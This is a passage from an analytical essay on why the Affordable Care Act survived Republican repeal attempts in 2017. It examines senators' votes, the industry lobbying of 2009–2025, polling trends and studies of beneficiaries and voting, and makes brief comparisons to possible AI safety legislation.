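- **Lisa Murkowski of Alaska** did not comment on this vote. She had already asked for the bill to go back to committee for the normal process, according to Charisma News' *Here Are the 6 Republicans Who Changed Their Minds About Obamacare*.
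- **John McCain of Arizona** did not comment on it either. He had said that he opposed repeal without a replacement, and had proposed three amendments to deal with concerns about Medicaid.

Five of the six came from states that had expanded Medicaid, and the sixth came from Tennessee, which had not. In July 2017, 20 of the 52 Republican senators represented expansion states. Five of those 20 voted against repeal with delay, compared with two of the other 32. The numbers are small, but the difference fits the constituency explanation.

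The other 15 Republicans from expansion states voted for repeal. They included Jeff Flake of Arizona and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who represented the same voters and hospitals as McCain and Murkowski. Having many beneficiaries at home may have made Republicans more likely to break with the party, but most of those who had them did not.

It is also hard to know how far to trust the stated reasons. Capito and Portman both voted for the Senate replacement the day before they rejected repeal with delay, although the replacement would also have cut Medicaid. Late changes to it may have satisfied them. They may also have felt free to support it because it needed sixty votes and was certain to fail. Capito, Portman and Heller all voted for the "skinny" bill, and Heller later co-sponsored Graham–Cassidy, even though Nevada had expanded Medicaid.

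A roll call records how senators voted, but not why. A Republican who voted no may have feared the voters, thought the bill would hurt people, or wanted a different bill. Public statements help a little, but politicians choose them with an audience in mind. Complaints about procedure are especially convenient for Republicans, who can make them without defending any part of Obamacare.

Still, the statements show which arguments these senators thought they could defend to Republican voters. None of the six said they had come to support the ACA as a whole. Several said that people in their states relied on something it paid for, or would suffer if insurers left.

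McCain still wanted to replace the ACA. He said he voted against the "skinny" bill because it offered no replacement and because he feared that the House might pass the "shell of a bill" at any time. He asked the Senate to hold hearings and listen to both parties and the governors. Michigan Public's *McCain Votes No, Dealing Potential Death Blow To Republican Health Care Efforts* (2017) also notes that in 2015 Trump had mocked McCain's wartime captivity, though the vote alone doesn't show whether that influenced him.

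Collins objected to repealing the ACA without Democratic votes. She said the Democrats had made "a big mistake" by passing it without Republican votes, and she did not want her own party to repeat it.

### Why Republicans could not agree on a replacement

Republicans had plenty of health plans, but Suderman (2017), in *Republicans Don't Lack a Plan to Replace Obamacare*, argues that the party lacked a shared theory of how health care should work. Some Republicans wanted the government to do much less, others mainly wanted lower premiums, and several had constituents who depended on the Medicaid expansion. During Obama's presidency, they could all vote for repeal without settling these differences.

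Trump made the problem harder by promising coverage for everyone, lower costs and no cuts to Medicaid. The first House bill would have cut taxes by about $900 billion and spending by about $1.2 trillion over ten years. Republicans could not give up that much revenue, reduce the deficit and still pay for as much coverage as before.

The parts of the ACA were also hard to separate, as Béland and colleagues point out. Reconciliation did not let Republicans rewrite most of the insurance rules.

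Senate Republicans were divided. Thirteen of the 52 voted against at least one of the three bills, but only Collins and Murkowski voted against all three. Paul, Graham, Mike Lee, Tom Cotton, Bob Corker and Jerry Moran voted against the replacement and then for repeal with delay. Alexander, Capito, McCain and Portman voted for the replacement and then against repeal with delay. Heller voted against both.

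Repeal with delay and the "skinny" bill would both have postponed the disagreement over a replacement. The first would have given Congress two years to find one, and the second would have left the job to a House-Senate conference. Republicans had gone seven years without agreeing on a plan, so it was reasonable to doubt that either approach would produce one.

### Constituencies or luck?

The argument that constituencies protect laws from repeal draws on history as well as on these votes. *Why Republicans will always struggle to repeal Obamacare* (2017) cites Paul Pierson's 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, which found that conservative governments generally failed to abolish large social programmes, even in parliamentary systems with fewer obstacles to repeal. One exception came in 1996, when Congress ended a major cash benefit for poor families, with Bill Clinton's signature.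 The politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money attributes this to the fact that only the poor received the benefit, but much the same could be said of the Medicaid expansion.

Brookings' *Why Republicans can’t – and won’t – repeal Obamacare* (2017), first published four days before Trump took office, predicted that the repeal effort would fail, partly because the political fallout would be devastating. A correct forecast is stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but a single one is still weak evidence.

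The alternative is that the law survived because of one senator and the Republicans' small Senate majority. If McCain had voted yes, the "skinny" bill would have tied 50–50, and Vice President Pence would have broken the tie to pass it. Fear of the voters is a weak explanation for McCain's vote, since he was seriously ill and would not have faced reelection until 2022. Heller, who was up for reelection in 2018, voted yes, a week after Trump publicly pressured him by asking whether he wanted to remain a senator.

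But the bill that McCain stopped would have left the ACA's main benefits alone, so it is misleading to say that the whole law was one vote from repeal. His vote was decisive only because Collins and Murkowski, who had opposed repeal more consistently, also voted no. If the House had passed the bill unchanged, the ACA would have lost its mandates and the device tax. Congress later removed the penalty on individuals and the device tax anyway. If the two chambers had gone to conference instead, a fuller bill would have needed another Senate vote, and the two fuller bills had just received 43 and 45 votes. A final conference bill might have done better, because senators would have been under great pressure to complete the repeal, so I am not confident that it would have failed. But McCain's vote probably did less to save the Medicaid expansion than the drama of that night suggests.

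The results also fit the theory that burdens are easier to remove than payments, since the "skinny" bill, which mostly removed burdens, came closest to passing. The comparison is imperfect because the replacement faced a sixty-vote test and some senators supported the "skinny" bill only to keep negotiations alive. But conservative opposition does not fully explain the replacement's defeat. Even if all six Republicans who rejected it but backed repeal with delay had voted yes, it would have had only 49 votes.

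About 94 per cent of Republican senators voted for the "skinny" bill. At that rate, it would have passed with 54 Republican seats, the number the party had held in 2015. About 87 per cent voted for repeal with delay, which at that rate would have needed 58 seats. This rough calculation may overstate the resistance, since some senators might have voted differently if theirs had been the deciding vote. A slightly better election for Republicans in 2016 could easily have ended the ACA's mandates, but ending the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits would have required either a much larger majority or a change of mind among senators who had already refused.

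## What insurers, hospitals, doctors and states did

If constituencies protected the ACA, the organisations that earned money from it should have defended it in 2017. Several of them had long fought health reform, and the political scientist Lawrence Brown called health providers, insurers and employers the "axis of opposition" to it. Bill Clinton largely excluded these groups from the negotiations over his health plan in 1993 and 1994, and insurers and employers helped defeat it. Giaimo (2014) argues in *Interest Groups, Think Tanks, and Health Care Policy (1960s-Present)* that Barack Obama succeeded partly because he bargained with them from the start.

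### The bargains of 2009 and 2010

In May 2009 the main associations of doctors, hospitals, insurers, drug makers and device makers promised Obama that they would help slow the growth of health costs, but did not say how. Over the following months, most of them negotiated what they would pay towards the law and what they would get in return. The figures below come mainly from KFF Health News' *Doctors, Hospitals, Insurers, Pharma Come Out Ahead With Health Bill*.

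| Group | Cost over ten years | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | $155 billion in lower federal payments | At least $170 billion expected from treating fewer uninsured patients |
| Drug makers | $84.8 billion in fees, rebates and discounts | More insured customers, and no power for Medicare to negotiate prices |
| Insurers | $132 billion less for private Medicare plans, and $70 billion in new taxes | Tens of millions of new customers, and no government-run competitor |
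| Doctors | Little | More insured patients, and temporary increases in some Medicare and Medicaid fees |

Obama had proposed cutting payments to hospitals by $220 billion, and the hospitals negotiated this down to $155 billion (PBS, 2009). About two-thirds of the savings came from smaller yearly increases in what Medicare and Medicaid paid them. Much of the rest came from cutting a fund for hospitals that treat many uninsured people. The hospital associations said this fund would not shrink until 2015, and then only if more people had gained insurance (Reichard, 2009, *Biden Announces Deal with Hospitals to Cut Medicare, Medicaid Payments*). Most of the other cuts would apply whether or not that happened.

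Hospitals also feared a "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private ones and might pay hospitals at Medicare's low rates. The Christian Science Monitor's *Healthcare reform* (2009) described the hospitals' deal as a kind of political insurance against such a plan. Congress later dropped the public option, mainly because too few senators would vote for it.

The drug makers' deal was less formal. Billy Tauzin, who led their trade association, PhRMA, said it was unwritten but that the White House had "blessed" it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House deal with drug firms draws flak*. The companies offered $80 billion, including half-price brand-name drugs for older people who had reached the gap in Medicare's drug coverage. PhRMA also promised to spend $150 million on ads supporting the reform, Giaimo writes.

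In notes from 2011, now in the Obama Presidential Library's *Binder* (2026), White House lawyers compared this deal with the final law and cited press reports for several of the industry's gains. An amendment to allow cheaper imported drugs failed in the Senate despite winning 51 votes to 48. The law gave biologic drugs, which are made from living cells, 12 years of protection from competing copies. White House officials had publicly supported seven years, in a letter sent four days after the deal became public.

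Insurers never reached a comparable deal. They agreed to stop refusing sick customers as long as everyone had to buy insurance, but the penalty for going uninsured in the final law started at only $95. Their trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), commissioned a forecast from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which predicted steep premium increases but later distanced itself from the forecast.

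The White House also invited medical device makers to negotiate, but they did not make a deal. They soon pressed Congress to repeal the law's tax on their products.

The sponsors could bargain this way because the law would bring the health industry so many paying customers. A law that only requires AI developers to test their models would bring them no comparable benefit.

### Seven lobbies in the repeal fight

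In *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017*, Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues (2018) studied seven national groups to test whether the old opponents had changed sides. The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors, the American Hospital Association represents hospitals in general, and the Federation of American Hospitals represents for-profit ones. AHIP was the only insurance group. The business groups were the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Federation of Independent Business (which represents small firms) and Small Business Majority (a smaller and more liberal organisation).

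The researchers searched the groups' websites and the wider web for letters to lawmakers, testimony, policy briefs and press releases. They used these to record whether each group supported or opposed the ACA and its main provisions, and then counted the documents by type and date.

Five of the seven groups opposed repeal: the doctors, both hospital groups, the insurers and Small Business Majority. They produced 81 of the 95 documents. The American Hospital Association had the most, with 25, followed by the AMA with 21. The Chamber and the National Federation of Independent Business supported repeal but produced only seven documents each. Some of the Chamber's seven were joint efforts with hospitals and insurers to preserve certain ACA subsidies.

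Hoornbeek and colleagues classed a group as supporting the ACA if it opposed even one repeal bill, which is a weak test of support. Their total also counts a joint letter once for every group in the sample that signed it. They left out drug makers, patient groups and state governments.

The overall pattern still fits the resource theory, which predicts that groups will defend a law that brings them money. But the researchers found several things that money did not explain well:

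- The two small-business groups took opposite sides, although both represented small firms. One emphasised the cost of regulation and the other emphasised access to insurance. Small Business Majority did not even oppose the requirement that larger employers offer insurance.
- Some groups changed their positions over time. The Chamber fought the law hard until 2014, when its president said that the ACA was here to stay. In early 2017 AHIP seemed to regard the end of the individual mandate as inevitable, but later it campaigned to keep it.
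- It was often unclear whether a group had gained overall. Insurers received subsidies and customers but also had to cover expensive patients.

Hoornbeek and colleagues suggest that ideology and party ties explain some of this. They did not control for either, so they cannot separate the effects of a group's financial interest from those of its politics.

Another problem is that the groups were much quieter when the government cut back parts of the law than they had been during the debates on repeal. The data include 32 documents from the two months of the House debate and 49 from the five months of the Senate debate, but only nine from October to December 2017, when the Trump administration ended one set of subsidies and Congress removed the penalty for going uninsured. All nine were joint statements, so they may represent as few as two letters. The groups may have cared less about these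 losses than about full repeal, or decided that they could not win.

### Hospitals

Hospitals had the clearest reason to defend the law. They must treat people in an emergency even if those people can't pay, and they often collect little or nothing from patients without insurance. The industry calls the unpaid cost uncompensated care. Medicaid usually pays less than Medicare or private insurers, but more than uninsured patients do. The Medicaid expansion could therefore raise a hospital's income even if it treated the same patients as before.

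Hoornbeek and colleagues cite an estimate that uncompensated care fell by $6.2 billion in the expansion states. Another estimate was that repeal would cost hospitals at least $165 billion in revenue. The two hospital associations commissioned the second estimate, so they had an interest in a large number.

Hospitals had another reason to fight repeal. In the 2009 bargain, they had accepted lower federal payments in exchange for more insured patients. If Congress had taken away the insurance without restoring the payments, many hospitals would have been worse off than if the ACA had never passed.

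Hospitals had the strongest financial interest in the law and produced the most documents defending it, as the resource theory predicts. A stronger test would compare hospitals in states that expanded Medicaid with similar hospitals in states that did not. A study of national associations cannot make this comparison, because their members come from both groups of states.

### Insurers

The insurers' record is much more mixed. Many had left the marketplaces, partly because too few healthy people were buying their plans, as HealthLeaders reported. But the industry was doing well overall. Private insurers run much of Medicaid under contract, so a company could lose money on marketplace customers and gain from the Medicaid expansion.

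The first House repeal bill would have ended the tax on health insurers, which insurers badly wanted. HealthLeaders described industry leaders as "giddy" about this but worried about losing the mandate. Anthem, one of the largest insurers, urged Congress to move quickly, according to Hot Air's *Anthem endorses Obamacare repeal bill* (2017), a post on a conservative blog that quotes the trade magazine *Modern Healthcare*. Anthem praised the end of the tax and the promise to continue some subsidies for the time being.

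AHIP offered its comments on the House bill "in the spirit of working collaboratively with Congress". It asked for more generous tax credits and raised concerns about the proposed limits on Medicaid funding, Talking Points Memo reported. The group was trying to improve the bill, which is hard to reconcile with Hoornbeek and colleagues' finding that AHIP consistently opposed repeal.

Insurers' most urgent demand concerned cost-sharing payments, which reimbursed them for the lower deductibles the ACA requires them to give lower-income marketplace customers. If the payments stopped, insurers would still have to give the discounts. In April 2017 AHIP, hospitals, doctors and the Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to guarantee the money. In their letter, which the American Hospital Association published, they wrote that 7 million people, nearly 60 per cent of marketplace customers, received the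 discounts.

Hospitals and doctors were trying to defeat the repeal bill, while insurers mostly avoided the fight and pressed for their payments, according to a news summary published in May by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. After the House passed the bill, AHIP again put the payments first and asked for them to be guaranteed through 2019, according to Migneault, a trade journalist.

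Béland and colleagues write that the administration stopped the payments to insurers that autumn, and that Republican leaders in the Senate blocked a bipartisan bill to restore them. Insurers later sued the government for money they said it owed them.

Insurers opposed parts of the Senate's repeal plans over the summer, including the "skinny" bill. But they intervened sparingly, and never as forcefully as they did against Graham–Cassidy in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Healthcare*. AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced their opposition to Graham–Cassidy on September 20, six days before Mitch McConnell dropped it.

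In a letter, AHIP objected that Graham–Cassidy would destabilise the market, cut Medicaid and weaken protection for sick people. The Washington Examiner's *Health insurers oppose Graham-Cassidy bill, citing single-payer concerns* reported that AHIP also feared some states would use their new freedom to replace private insurance with a government system. Unlike the earlier repeal bills, Graham–Cassidy kept the tax on insurers (Insurance Journal, 2017). The letter doesn't show how AHIP would have responded if the bill had repealed the tax.

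Insurers behaved like businesses protecting particular sources of income, so they were useful allies of the ACA when a bill threatened that income, but possible supporters of repeal when one offered them a better deal.

### Doctors, patients and older people

Doctors gained less directly from the ACA than hospitals did. The law's higher Medicaid fees for primary care lasted only through 2014, and some doctors complained about the cost of new regulations. Conservative members of the American Medical Association revolted against the individual mandate in 2010, but by 2017 the association was one of the law's most active defenders.

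The AMA's position was probably close to that of many doctors. In one survey of primary care doctors, about 15 per cent wanted full repeal and 73 per cent wanted smaller changes. The AMA presented its opposition to Graham–Cassidy as a matter of medical ethics, saying the bill violated the principle "first do no harm", according to a news summary from the Commonwealth Fund. Money may have mattered too, since doctors earn more when more patients have insurance, but it does not easily explain on its own why the AMA produced almost as many documents as the American Hospital Association.

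Patient groups depended on the law's revenue even less. The American Heart Association, the March of Dimes and 14 other patient and provider groups urged the Senate to oppose Graham–Cassidy. They were defending a regulation in which their members had a large personal stake, since many had conditions that insurers used to either refuse to cover or cover only at a high price.

AARP opposed the House bill for similar reasons. The bill would have let insurers charge older adults up to five times as much as younger ones, instead of three times. This would have hurt people in their fifties and early sixties, who can join AARP but are too young for Medicare. MedCity News also listed AARP among the opponents of Graham–Cassidy.

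Three days after the insurers announced their position, six associations of doctors, hospitals and insurers published a joint statement against the bill, *Joint Letter Regarding the Graham-Cassidy-Heller-Johnson Legislation* (AHIP, 2017). They argued in part that the bill gave states "an impossible task", because states would have too little time to rebuild their insurance markets and Medicaid programmes, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

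### Republican governors

Governors of expansion states had a financial reason to oppose repeal. The federal government's share of the expansion's cost was due to settle at 90 per cent in 2020, while its share for other Medicaid patients can be as low as 50 per cent. If Congress had cut the expansion to that lower rate, a state would have had to pay 50 per cent of the cost instead of 10 per cent, or stop covering those patients.

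The expansion also helped state budgets by reducing what states spent on care for uninsured people. At the start of 2017, 16 of the expansion states had Republican governors. Béland and colleagues name John Kasich of Ohio, Rick Snyder of Michigan and Brian Sandoval of Nevada among those who defended the law. In September, 11 governors, five of them Republicans, urged the Senate to reject Graham–Cassidy, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer, *Insurers Come Out Swinging Against New Republican Health Care Bill*.

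The National Association of Medicaid Directors, which represents the officials who run Medicaid in all 50 states, went further. It opposed the plan to limit federal payments per person and called the Medicaid changes in the Graham–Cassidy bill the "largest intergovernmental transfer of financial risk" in American history. The directors worked for governors of both parties, including many who had refused the expansion. They objected to cuts across all of Medicaid, which existed long before the ACA.

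The Republican governors who defended Obamacare are among the best evidence for the constituency explanation, because they went against their party's position. But they had chosen to expand Medicaid, so they may already have been more pragmatic than other Republicans, and the expansion money may have changed their politics less than it appears.

Despite the money on offer, 19 states had refused the expansion by the end of 2016. Some state chambers of commerce saw it as a boost to the local economy, but conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity had campaigned against it. The governors of Ohio and Nevada defended the law, but their states' Republican senators both voted for the "skinny" bill.

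### What lobbying records leave out

In spring 2017 Associated Press reporter Alonso-Zaldivar credited the law's "surprising staying power" in large part to doctors, hospitals and other health groups. That is plausible, but there is better evidence that these groups opposed repeal than that their opposition affected the outcome. The American Medical Association, the American Hospital Association and AARP all opposed the House repeal bill, and the House passed it anyway.

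An organisation's public statements may hide what it does in private. While AHIP publicly supported the general idea of reform in 2009, it gave the Chamber of Commerce $86.2 million to oppose the bill, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AHIP donated $86M to lobby against health reform law*. The money made up more than 40 per cent of the contributions the Chamber received that year and paid for advertisements, polling and local events.

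The law did not require the Chamber to name its donors. In January 2010 the *National Journal* reported that six large insurers had paid $10 million to $20 million for some of the advertisements (summarised in KFF Health News, *Major Insurers Funded Chamber Of Commerce Ads Attacking Health Bills*). The full figure emerged that November, when Bloomberg reporters found the payment in tax records and a source identified AHIP as the donor (CJR, 2010). Someone who studied only AHIP's letters and press releases from 2009 would have missed these payments.

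Lobbying totals do not show how much a group spent on the ACA, because they cover every issue the group works on and disclosure forms do not divide the money by issue. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals and nursing homes spent $99.63 million on federal lobbying in 2017, when Congress was trying to repeal the ACA, and slightly more in 2018, when it was not. Much of the 2018 lobbying concerned Medicare payments and drug discounts.

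The forms can also be vague about the issues. According to a press clipping from the Cato Institute, the AMA's form in early 2017 did not specifically name the ACA or the House repeal bill, although the AMA was openly fighting repeal. Becker's ASC Review put drug makers' lobbying spending that year at about $278 million, far more than hospitals spent. It is unclear from that total how much was spent on the ACA, or for which side.

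Researchers could not tell from even a perfect record of lobbying whether it changed a vote. Lobbyists often concentrate on lawmakers who already agree with them, and a group may join a fight late because it expects to win. To measure influence, researchers would need to know how the same lawmakers would have voted without the pressure. The closest they can come is to look at another year when the same groups fought for the same programmes.

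### The same lobbies in 2025

In 2025 Republicans again controlled Congress and the presidency, and they planned large cuts to Medicaid. The enhanced credits were due to expire at the end of the year. Axios (2025) reported in April that hospital groups had warned the combination could be ruinous, especially for rural hospitals.

Most of the main lobbies increased their spending:

| Group | April–June 2024 | April–June 2025 |
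|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | $6.1 million | $6.2 million |
| AHIP | $2.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Federation of American Hospitals | $480,000 | $1.1 million |
| America's Essential Hospitals, which represents hospitals serving many poor patients | $450,000 | $520,000 |

They lost on the main questions. Congress passed the Medicaid cuts in July, and the enhanced credits expired on schedule. Axios (2025), which compiled the figures above, concluded that Republican lawmakers had "largely shrugged off" the warnings about harm to hospitals and patients.

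Several groups did win narrower concessions. Doctors recovered part of an earlier cut in their Medicare fees. Drug makers kept out of the bill a plan to tie American drug prices to those abroad. Congress also gave states $50 billion over five years for rural health, which softened one of the hospitals' strongest objections. Republican leaders had tried something similar in 2017, when they offered senators from Ohio and West Virginia extra funding for opioid addiction treatment.

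The defeat shows that a law is not safe just because powerful industries earn money from it. Hospitals and insurers had at least as much at stake in the ACA in 2025 as in 2017, because far more people had coverage through it. They lobbied for it both times, so their lobbying cannot by itself explain why Congress rejected repeal in 2017 and passed large cuts in 2025.

The claim may still hold in a weaker form, in which lobbies can prevent the complete removal of a programme but not a large reduction. The 2025 law cut Medicaid but did not abolish the expansion, and the original premium tax credits continued. Lobbies also had a harder task with the enhanced credits in 2025, because they needed Congress to extend them, whereas in 2017 they only needed it not to repeal the ACA.

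But the expansion may have survived for reasons other than lobbying. Republicans may have feared the voters who used it, or some of them may no longer have wanted to abolish it. If fear of voters was the reason, signs of it should appear in what people who gained coverage thought of the law and in whether they voted.

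## Surveys and natural experiments on beneficiaries and voters

Republican lawmakers had reason to fear a voter backlash only if the ACA's users valued the law and voted, or if enough other voters valued it. The law's sponsors expected it to win people over. About two weeks before Obama signed it, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, said Congress had to pass the bill "so that you can find out what is in it", away from the controversy. The law took seven years to become popular, and the timing does not match the arrival of its benefits.

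### Approval ratings since 2010

Since 2010, KFF has asked Americans whether their opinion of the law is favourable or unfavourable, in a question that uses both names, the Affordable Care Act and Obamacare. The table shows the percentage with a favourable opinion. The figures up to 2025 come from Dionne and Keeney, and those for 2026 from KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024, updated in 2026) and *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026).

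| | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 42 | 69 | 34 | 11 |
| October 2014 | 36 | 59 | – | – |
| October 2017 | 51 | 77 | 53 | 22 |
| September 2025 | 64 | 94 | 64 | 36 |
| January 2026 | 58 | 91 | 62 | about 22 |
| March 2026 | 61 | 90 | 64 | 32 |

The main benefits began in January 2014, but approval that October was six points lower than in 2010, and ten points lower among Democrats. The failed website launch and the cancelled insurance policies probably explain much of the fall. A majority approved of the law by October 2017, after the Senate had rejected repeal. Approval rose again after the pandemic and the increase in the premium tax credits, and reached 62 per cent in March 2023.

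In KFF's polls, approval of the Affordable Care Act rose between October 2010 and September 2025 by 25 points among Democrats, 30 among independents and 25 among Republicans, but by 22 among all adults. Overall approval can rise by less than approval in every group when the groups' membership changes. If some Democrats who liked the law became independents, and some independents who liked it became Republicans, they would raise approval in their new groups without anyone changing their mind. KFF interviews different people each time, so its polls cannot show how much of the Republican increase came from this.

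The drop in January 2026 was probably real. KFF (2026) interviewed 1,426 adults, with a margin of error of 3 points for the whole sample and 6 for each party. Republicans accounted for most of the drop, which came when news coverage of the expiring enhanced credits peaked. By March their approval had recovered to 32 per cent, too close to the September figure to distinguish in a poll of this size. In October 2026, KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) still described opinion as generally favourable and divided by party.

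### Most supporters do not say the law helped them

In March 2022, about a quarter of adults told KFF that the ACA had helped them or their family, and one in five said it had hurt them. Only 12 per cent of adults said the main way it had helped was by letting someone in the family get or keep coverage. Even if everyone who felt helped approved of the law, they would make up less than half of its supporters.

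These answers undercount the people the law protects. KFF estimates that 27 per cent of adults under 65 have a condition that would have led insurers to refuse to sell them an individual policy before the ACA. Many of them have insurance through an employer and have never needed the protection. Dionne and Keeney suggest that such people value the law as a fallback if they lose their job.

However, many people do not know that the protection comes from the ACA. In June 2010, seven in ten adults knew that the law stopped insurers from refusing sick customers. By February 2024 only 39 per cent knew, although 67 per cent thought it very important to keep the rule. Over this period, approval of the law rose while knowledge of its most popular rule fell, which fits poorly with the theory that people support a law when they can trace a benefit to it.

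Another possibility is that Americans became more favourable to government health coverage in general. Dionne and Keeney credit the ACA with changing the country's outlook, citing Gallup polls in which the share who thought the federal government should make sure everyone has coverage rose from 42 per cent in 2013 to 62 per cent in 2024. But Gallup had found 69 per cent support in 2006, so much of the later rise may have been a recovery from an unusual low during the fight over the law.

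A Pew survey from November 2025 is more suggestive about Republicans. In it, 41 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican said the government had this responsibility, up from 31 per cent in 2020. Among those with lower incomes, the share was 60 per cent. These are the Republicans most likely to use Medicaid or a subsidised plan, but they may have held this view before they joined the party.

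### What changed when people gained insurance

Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as in a panel study, can show whether individuals change their minds. For *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler (2018) interviewed 1,200 adults in autumn 2010 and 792 of them again in autumn 2014. They analyzed two opinions separately: how much people thought the law had affected their own access to care, and whether they approved of the law as a whole. For each, they controlled for the person's 2010 answer in order to explain changes in opinion.

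People who had gained insurance had 2.7 times the odds of reporting that the law had a larger effect on their own access, compared with people who had insurance in both years. People who said the law's subsidies had helped them were also more likely to report a larger effect. Party made no significant difference.

But gaining insurance had no significant effect on approval of the law as a whole. Party, trust in government and beliefs about the law's effect on the country mattered much more. Jacobs and Mettler report these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. People who were one standard deviation more positive about the law's effect on the country were 0.46 standard deviations more supportive of the law. The corresponding figures were 0.18 for party and 0.10 for trust in government.

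Jacobs and Mettler take the 0.46 as evidence that concern for the country outweighed self-interest. That reading is doubtful because people who like a law usually also say it is good for the country, so the two questions nearly measure the same opinion. The null result for people who gained insurance is more informative, but the panel probably included few such people and could have missed a modest effect.

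The study also found signs of resentment. People who lost their insurance or remained without it became less supportive of the law. People who had used the subsidies were more likely than others to think the law had raised their taxes. Jacobs and Mettler suspect that these people knew about the penalty for going uninsured and disliked being threatened with it.

*Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2022) summarises other early studies that found more feedback. Katherine McCabe found that people whose insurance situation improved came to view the law more favourably. Democrats were more likely to credit the law when their situation improved, and Republicans were more likely to blame it when theirs got worse. Adrienne Hosek followed marketplace customers in 2013 and 2014 and found that some experiences with the law improved their opinion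 of it, whatever their party.

In a 2019 article, Daniel Hopkins and Kalind Parish used repeated national surveys to compare low-income people in states that expanded Medicaid with similar people in states that did not, before and after the expansion began. Support for the ACA rose modestly more in the expansion states. This is compatible with Jacobs and Mettler's result, since a much larger set of interviews can reveal an effect too small to detect in a panel of several hundred people.

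### Did the threat of repeal build support?

Mettler and colleagues continued the same panel to see whether the prospect of losing the law changed people's views. Of the 1,200 adults in the 2010 sample, 1,000 came from a random national sample. The researchers added the other 200, who were aged 18 to 64 with household incomes under $35,000, to study poorer people more reliably. They interviewed participants in September and October of 2010, 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. Of the original participants, 691 answered in both 2010 and 2018, and 524 answered all five times.

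Participants rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavourable) to 9 (strongly favourable), with 5 as neutral. They also said how important health care would be in their choice of candidates, on a five-point scale. Party ran from 1 for strong Republicans to 7 for strong Democrats. The researchers then estimated an equation of roughly this form:

support = a + b × (support in the previous wave) + c × party + d × (2018) + e × (party × 2018) + other factors

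The term "2018" equals 1 in that year and 0 in earlier years, and stands for the threat of repeal. The coefficient c measures the usual gap between the parties, and e measures how much that gap changed in 2018. The estimate of e was negative, so the gap narrowed.

Strong Republicans' predicted rating rose from about 3 in the earlier waves to about 4 in 2018. Strong Democrats' rating was about 6 and rose less. The gap shrank from roughly three points to two, mostly because Republicans disliked the law less, though their rating was still unfavourable.

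In 2018, support for the law rose about 0.65 points more among people with incomes under $35,000 than among people with higher incomes. Support rose most among people who said the law had not affected their own access to care, until it roughly matched support among those who said the law had helped a great deal.

Mettler and colleagues attribute the increase partly to loss aversion and partly to the attention the repeal effort drew to the law. Loss aversion may explain the change among poorer people, who had the most to lose, but it is a weaker explanation for people who saw no benefit to themselves. Those people may have noticed protections they had taken for granted, or worried about someone else.

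The threat also changed how much people said health care would affect their vote. Health care became much more important to strong Democrats in 2018 and less important to strong Republicans. A Republican senator would therefore have had fewer voters at home eager to punish a vote against repeal, and more Democrats eager to punish a vote for it. But the 2018 interviews were done more than a year after the main repeal votes, so they can't show what senators faced at the time. KFF's polls help a little with the timing, since they show approval rising after the repeal attempts of summer 2017.

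The study's main weakness is that its only measure of the threat is the year 2018. Opinion could have shifted by then because Obama had left office, because the marketplaces had been running for almost five years, or because voters often turn against the policies of whichever party is in power. The researchers found no similar shift in opinion on Social Security spending or immigration, which makes a general swing against Trump a less likely explanation. The results also held, though the effects were generally smaller, when they compared each person only with that person's own earlier answers. But the whole country faced the threat at once, so there was no unthreatened group for comparison.

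By 2016 the study had also lost 38 per cent of the participants who disliked the law in 2010 and 34 per cent of those who liked it. The difference is small, and the researchers adjusted for it with survey weights.

Republican opinion moved the other way during the 2025 dispute over the enhanced credits. In September, 59 per cent of Republicans wanted Congress to extend the credits, according to SSRS, which helps run KFF's polls. By early November, during a government shutdown over the issue, half did (KFF, 2025). Their approval of the ACA as a whole also fell over the winter. After the credits expired, 67 per cent of all adults said Congress was wrong to let them expire, but 31 per cent had heard nothing about the expiry.

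The 2017 repeal effort threatened Medicaid and rules that protect almost everyone, whereas the 2025 expiry mainly affected marketplace customers, and that difference may matter. Still, the 2025 episode shows that threatening part of the law does not reliably make it more popular among voters of the party making the threat.

Mettler and colleagues doubt that many other laws would benefit from a threat the way the ACA did. They point out that industries usually weaken regulations quietly, while agencies work out the technical details, and that the public did not notice when this happened to the Dodd–Frank banking law. An AI safety law could be weakened in the same way. If nobody announces a plan to repeal it, the public may never feel the alarm that helped the ACA.

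### Medicaid and voting

People who gained Medicaid were among the Americans least likely to vote. If the expansion led more of them to vote, politicians would have had a stronger reason to protect it.

Clinton and Sances (2018), in *The Politics of Policy*, tested this by comparing 1,348 counties in 32 states, all within 100 miles of a border between a state that had expanded Medicaid by 2014 and one that had not. For example, a poor adult in Kentucky could newly get Medicaid, while a similar person just across the border in Tennessee could not.

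Neighbouring states differ in other ways, such as their election laws and campaigns. Clinton and Sances therefore also compared counties where many adults had incomes low enough for the expansion with counties where few did. They used the median county, where about 22 per cent of adults under 65 were poor enough, as the dividing line. Their estimate of the extra effect in poorer counties was:

extra effect = (change in poorer counties − change in richer counties, expansion states) − (the same difference, other states)

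Anything that affected all of a state's counties equally, such as a close race for governor, cancels out of this calculation.

The expansion reduced the share of uninsured adults by three to four percentage points in the richer counties and about ten in the poorer ones. Voter registration rose by three to four points in the poorer counties and did not detectably rise in the richer ones. The increase was still present in 2016. Turnout in the poorer counties was up to three points higher in 2014, but this effect was gone by the 2016 election.

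The Medicaid application process may explain the registrations, because a 1993 law requires public assistance agencies to offer voter registration, and some applicants could therefore register at the same time. Registering is easier than voting, and people can do it without feeling grateful for a law or wanting to protect it.

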